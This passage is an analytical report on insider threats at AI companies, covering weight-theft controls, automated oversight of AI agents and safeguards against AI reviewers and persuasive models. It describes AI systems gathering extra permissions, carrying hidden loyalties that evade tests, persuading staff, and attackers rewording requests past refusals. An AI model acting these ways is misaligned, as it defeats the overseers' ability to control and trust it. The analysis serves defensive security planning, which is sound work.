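Most of the people spoke to the two news organisations anonymously, and disappointed employees may give a one-sided picture. But the accounts agree that managers had heard about the problems and had a commercial reason to put off fixing them.

### How model weights differ from gold and warheads

An inventory can reveal that gold or a warhead has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. The company therefore has to stop or notice the copying while it happens.

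The large size of a model's weights file makes it easier to protect. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. But an office connection of one gigabit per second could send a terabyte to a thief in a little over two hours. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code on the weights in a secure environment, as long as each takes out no more than one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte file.

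A thief might need much less than the whole file, though. Models often still work well with their weights stored less precisely, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

| Researchers copying together | Time to copy one terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 8 years |
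| 10 | 8 years | 10 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

The number of people needed to defeat a limit of this kind depends on how long the secret has to last. If the model will be obsolete in a year, one or two disloyal researchers are not enough, but ten are. RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts with such an allowance, for example at 50. Some of the experts called output limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

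Many nuclear weapons have a built-in lock, so a thief can't simply use a stolen one. Ordinary model weights have no such lock. The nearest equivalent is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this, but in 2024 the versions available for AI processors were still immature and did not protect against hardware tampering.

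Guards at an arsenal rarely need to open a weapon, but AI researchers work with models every day, and some study the weights to find out how a model reaches its answers. RAND warns that popular tools for this research and for fixing faults give users full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's rules for level 3. Banning the tools outright would hamper some of the people trying to make a company's models safer.

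Researchers can often work without direct access to a model's weights. Many only need to run data through a model and see the result, or adjust it through training, and a company can build a restricted program for each task. Those who need complete freedom can work on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. Both arrangements take money and time, but they let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Unlike a bank, which can close its vault overnight, a company with a popular chatbot has to keep the weights loaded on working machines at all hours.

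Competitive pressure is harder to address by designing better controls. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to Reuters. Controls that slowed a company's research by 5% would set it back about 55 days over three years, and it could lose its lead if a rival were only a month behind.

But theft can also erase a company's lead. Suppose a theft of weights would wipe out an advantage of 180 days, and the controls reduce the risk as much as the two-of-six rule did at the hypothetical company. If each engineer has a 10% chance of helping an outsider, the controls cut the risk of theft from 47% to 11%. That saves 65 days on average, slightly more than the 55 days lost to the controls, so they are only just worth having on commercial grounds alone. If each engineer's chance is only 1%, the controls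 save about 10 days. A manager who underestimates the threat will therefore see security as a waste of time, and the company may not learn that this was wrong, because the original weights are still there after a theft.

The public also bears harms that the company doesn't count, such as an attack carried out with a stolen model. One company can't do much about those harms alone. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 11% chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one loses them is 44%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 38%, but if all five do, it falls to 5%. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't adopt similar ones. This is the main argument for a legal minimum, which would also stop careful companies from falling behind their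 rivals because of their precautions.

### Pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes are a closer comparison for AI companies than vaults or arsenals. Their scientists have to handle the dangerous material to do their work, and someone can steal it without anything appearing to be missing, because a few drops are enough to grow more.

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from, so some doubt about his guilt remains.

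Ivins was responsible for a flask of anthrax spores that the FBI identified as the source. He had worked alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. If he was guilty, one person was enough to carry out the attack, and a rule against working alone with such material would have made the crime harder.

Many scientists opposed making such a rule universal. A second person in a high-containment laboratory is one more person an accident can infect. Experiments also run at night and at weekends, when few colleagues are around. If ten scientists each spend 20 hours a week with the microbes, giving each a companion who only watches would take another 200 hours of trained staff time a week. Letting pairs do their own experiments side by side takes much less extra staff time, but each scientist then pays less attention to the other. A companion could also easily miss a scientist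 pocketing a tiny sample. Some laboratories preferred cameras, which add no risk of infection but depend on someone watching the recordings.

Counting the stock did not solve the problem either. In 2009 the Fort Detrick laboratory suspended most of its research to check its freezers and found more than 9,200 vials that its database didn't list. Even a correct count would not have revealed a few drops missing from a vial.

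The same year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against putting everyone with access to dangerous pathogens through a national reliability programme like the one for nuclear weapons staff. The board found too little evidence that such programmes could identify a dangerous insider to justify the burden on research, and feared that they would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred stronger local practices, such as careful hiring and a culture in which staff feel responsible for reporting worrying behaviour.

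A later review of Ivins's case complicates that advice. In 2011 a panel of behavioural experts concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with the material, and that the army could have discovered that history. But the panel knew whom it was looking for, and a programme that applied the same criteria to thousands of scientists would also have flagged many harmless people, for the reasons given earlier about accurate alarms.

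The government eventually adopted stricter rules for a few of the most dangerous microbes. Since 2012 it has required laboratories that hold them to assess each person's suitability before granting access, and to keep assessing it afterwards. It did not impose a general two-person rule.

AI companies can copy this grading by danger, which would spare most of their researchers the heaviest restrictions. They also have less reason than the scientists did to object to two-person rules. A computer can block the release of a file until a second person approves it, and can log every attempt, without endangering that person or requiring them to stay in the room. It can also measure how much data leaves a machine, while nobody can reliably measure what leaves a laboratory on a glove. The scientists' objections apply more strongly to research ideas, which colleagues share in conversation.

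The two fields differ most in what the law requires. Since 2002, American law has required government approval, including an FBI background check, for everyone with access to the listed pathogens. Neither California's AI law nor New York's requires any such check on the people who can copy a frontier model's weights.

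## When AI systems do the work of staff

Approval rules deliberately make some harms require several people, but other harms have required several people simply because they took so much work. A chief executive who wanted to spy on every employee needed investigators to read the messages, and one who wanted a hidden flaw in a product needed engineers to build it in. Any of these people could refuse or tell somebody. If AI systems do the work instead, the smallest group able to cause the harm can shrink to the few people who instruct the systems.

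In the earlier example of a hidden test result, 20 employees knew about it and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report was 88%. If AI agents had done the work of 18 of them, only two people would have known, and the chance would have fallen to 19%.

Automation can also reduce exposure. If agents took over routine storage work and the hypothetical company needed only two storage engineers instead of six, an outsider would have fewer people to approach. If each engineer had a 10% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would fall from 47% to 19%. Automation also doesn't weaken an approval rule that the system enforces. If copying the weights takes two people's consent, one engineer with a thousand agents still needs a colleague's consent. The danger is greatest for harms that no rule covers because nobody thought a few people could carry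 them out.

### Human refusal as a check on power

Forethought applies this argument to countries in its work on AI-enabled coups. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what leaders can do. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. A leader with an AI workforce that obeyed only him would not need to persuade anyone to support him, and could replace people who went on strike. An AI system built to obey the president would have dismissed the Watergate prosecutor as soon as Nixon asked.

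Organisations have never been able to depend on staff to refuse to take part in wrongdoing. The settlement clerks at Barings recorded what Leeson told them to, and many of the missile officers at Malmstrom went along with cheating. One reply to Forethought, then, is that companies could build AI systems that refuse more reliably than people do. Such a system has no salary or family to threaten, and its developer can test its refusals before giving it any work.

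Forethought wants AI systems to refuse but says it is hard to specify when. Laws, instructions, social norms and morality often conflict. A system may not know enough about a situation to judge whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree. A system that refuses whenever it is unsure would be much less useful. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system replaces senior staff. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. The system then follows any legal instruction, including some that prepare the way for a coup.

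A leader who controls a model's training can weaken its objections, which he can't do to an employee's conscience, or have the model build a hidden loyalty into the next one. Refusals by copies of one model are also not independent. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, someone who can reword the request ten times, with the same chance each time, will succeed at least once in 65% of cases. If he had asked ten employees in turn, one of them would probably have reported him.

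The officials who defied Nixon mattered partly because the public heard what they had done. If an AI system refuses an instruction and the only record is a log nobody reads, the person who gave the instruction can quietly try something else. A company can make refusals more useful by sending serious ones to a reviewer who doesn't report to that person, and by requiring several people to approve any change to what its internal models will refuse.

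### Anthropic's figures on its own automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic measured all this itself, and nobody outside the company has confirmed all the figures. The company also thinks that 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, but that is a judgement about where the technology is heading.

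Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a brief request while a person supervised. Anthropic did not rate any measured area as fully autonomous.

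People can examine very little of what so many agents do. An automated monitor checks each action before an agent takes it, and another system reviews the records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share flagged at one or two in every 1,000. On those figures, staff look at about one record in every one to two million. Seeing the cases that the software ranks highest is far better than seeing a random sample, but staff still depend on the software's choices. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

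Automation also makes colleagues less aware of one another's work. An Anthropic employee wrote that getting help with a script from a colleague used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", whereas asking Claude is faster and creates no debt. A colleague asked to help with an odd script might also have wondered what it was for.

### When AI writes faster than people can read

A reviewer who has twice as much to read may stop reading closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at an unnamed medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer got accepted. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

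Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
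| People approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes with no human review roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%. Since the total number of changes also tripled, about nine times as many had no human review as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. A good change may need no comment, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the change.

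In the company's code, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more repairs in the following two weeks. Changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others made by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. However, the researchers caution that their measures miss many defects and any long-term costs. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, and developers chose when to start using the tools.

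These measures are even weaker as evidence of protection against insiders, because people reverse a change when they notice a problem with it. The backdoor in XZ Utils was designed to go unnoticed, and a company that had accepted a similar one would still have had few reversals. The study counted ordinary changes and did not test whether reviewers would catch sabotage.

Using AI to review code may not relieve the people who still have to review it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up, although many thought it improved quality and speed. Some also worried about relying on it too much. One company, StrongDM, goes further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

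### Whether an AI system can be the second approver

If human reviewers can't keep up, a company may be tempted to let an AI system give the second approval. There is a reasonable case for this. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour. It has no debts or family, so bribery and coercion don't work on it in the usual way. It can also catch bugs that people miss. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on its chatbot's website.

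It would also have missed about two-thirds of them, and all of these were accidents that nobody had tried to hide. Deception and persuasion, the other two ways to compromise a person, can work on an AI system. Martin and Mercer note that models tend to agree with their users, that flattery can change their answers, and that training a model to follow instructions can make it easier to manipulate. An attacker with access to the same model can also try a thousand versions of a harmful change in private until one passes, while a human reviewer might report the second attempt.

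Adding copies of the reviewer has limited benefit. Suppose a model misses 20% of harmful changes, half of them through random slips and half because of a blind spot in its training. Ten copies will catch almost all the slips, but they share the blind spot, so together they still miss about 10%. Ten independent reviewers who each missed 20% would together miss about one in ten million. If the same model also wrote the change, the reviewer may accept the author's mistakes as correct.

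Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues may notice when someone starts to behave oddly. This removes some shared causes of failure, such as a fault that one developer introduced. But vendors train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may still share some blind spots. An organisation can measure this overlap with the test suggested earlier for human approvers.

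Even a very accurate AI reviewer does not by itself add anyone to the smallest sufficient group. At the hypothetical company, changing the deployed model's instructions requires two of the ten product engineers. If an AI system replaces the second engineer, one person can make a harmful change alone by finding wording that the system accepts. An administrator who can edit the reviewer's instructions can do it more easily. The AI reviewer still makes the attack harder, but the company should record the size of the group as one.

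An approver is also answerable for what she signs. If she approves a theft, she can lose her job or go to prison, which gives her a reason to look carefully. Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, or who should answer for it instead. They recall an argument from the 1970s that, for this reason, a computer should never make a management decision.

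A company can use AI to review every change and require a second person's approval only for the few that could do serious harm, such as changes to access rules, model instructions or the code that guards the weights. If these are 2% of all changes, and AI has tripled the total, the number people have to review is 6% of the total before AI. A fixed list of protected files is a safer way to select these changes than an AI system, which would then control what people see.

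### Vetting AI systems as insiders

An AI agent that can read files and change code has the same kind of access as an employee. Martin and Mercer compared the measures organisations use against human insiders with those they could use against AI insiders. Most measures for people already inside the organisation carry over to AI agents, but most of those for applicants do not.

| Measure for people | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
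|---|---|---|
| Checking qualifications and work history | Tests before use, and the developer's published description of the model | An upgraded model may get less scrutiny than the original |
| Checking criminal records | The model's reputation among users and vendors | In 2025 no body kept a record of misconduct by AI systems |
| Looking for debts and suspicious contacts | Examining the data used in training | There is no direct equivalent |
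| Limiting access and controlling what leaves | The same | AI systems often get very broad access because it makes them useful |
| Dismissal | Withdrawing the system | Every copy may have the same fault |
| Procedures for leavers | None | Martin and Mercer doubt that a removed system could still do harm |

The last entry under "Dismissal" follows from the way companies use AI and is not in Martin and Mercer's comparison. A company that suspects one employee can suspend her and carry on, but if it suspects the model behind 30,000 agents, it may have to stop all of them, which managers will be reluctant to do. The model has then become a key person in the ordinary sense, because the work stops without it. A company can prepare by having an older model or one from another supplier ready, and by keeping enough staff who can still do the essential work themselves.

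An evaluator can run many tests on an AI model in a day, while forming a reliable view of a person takes far longer. A company can put a model in thousands of situations where it could misuse its access, which would be impractical and unfair to do to an employee. But a model with a hidden loyalty might behave well in every test and act only on a signal the testers don't know. Martin and Mercer also say there is little evidence on the psychology of AI systems.

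Their warning about access is the most practical. An AI system could accumulate permissions, as employees do, by telling an administrator that it can't finish a task without more access. A company can protect that administrator by requiring a second person to approve any lasting increase in an agent's access, and can have the extra access expire when the task ends, as it would for a storage engineer.

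### A few people who speak to new models first

A 2025 proposal addresses the risk that a new model might persuade the staff who work with it. Until checks were complete, only a few specially chosen employees, called "model whisperers", would talk to a newly trained model. They could not write code, change permissions or access the model weights, and they would never move to another job in the company. They would work in pairs, with the two members coming from different backgrounds. In the strictest version, the two could not talk to each other directly, and one would have to approve each of the model's answers before the other saw it.

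The plan applies separation of duties to persuasion by letting only a few people talk to a new model and giving them no access to anything worth stealing. Suppose 200 employees would normally try the model in its first weeks, and each has a 1% chance of being persuaded to act on its behalf. The chance that at least one is persuaded is 87%, and that person may have useful access. If only four people talk to it, and longer exposure raises each one's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one is persuaded falls to 19%. That person would still have to win over a colleague who has access. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

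The proposal makes three assumptions. The first is that persuasion is hard to detect, although the proposal's author put the chance of this at only 45%. The second is that persuasion works gradually, so a few words are not enough. The third, and most doubtful, is that a person whom the model has persuaded can't persuade others in the same way. Someone who is sincerely convinced can influence colleagues without an AI system's skill, because they already trust her and she can repeat the arguments that convinced her.

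Some details have better support. The author suggests limiting whisperers to less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. This suggests also limiting the length of each message, since a model can fit a lot of argument into one.

Pairing helps less than it seems to, because both people read the same words. Different backgrounds may make them respond differently, and keeping them apart prevents the persuasion that occurred within Schickora's pairs. Keeping them apart would also make the work lonely. Staff who have no prospect of another job in the company, and whose mental health it screens every few months, may become disgruntled, which other safeguards are meant to prevent.

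The plan's main weakness is that it creates a new group of key people. Whisperers can't copy a model, but for a time only they know what the model is like to deal with. If managers rely on their opinion when deciding whether to give it to everyone else, persuading one pair may be enough to get a dangerous model approved. An outsider who wanted to delay a rival's release could also bribe a pair to invent a problem. The company can reduce this risk by running automated tests before anyone talks to the model, as the author recommends, and giving the results directly to the people who decide. Whisperers could then raise an alarm on their own but could not clear a model that had failed the tests.

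The arrangement would also slow research at a company that works as Anthropic does. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development involves AI at least as a collaborator, and most researchers would have to wait several weeks for a better model. Once a model works as an agent, writing code and reports for the whole company, hundreds of people read its words every day, so limiting who may chat with it no longer limits whom it can influence.
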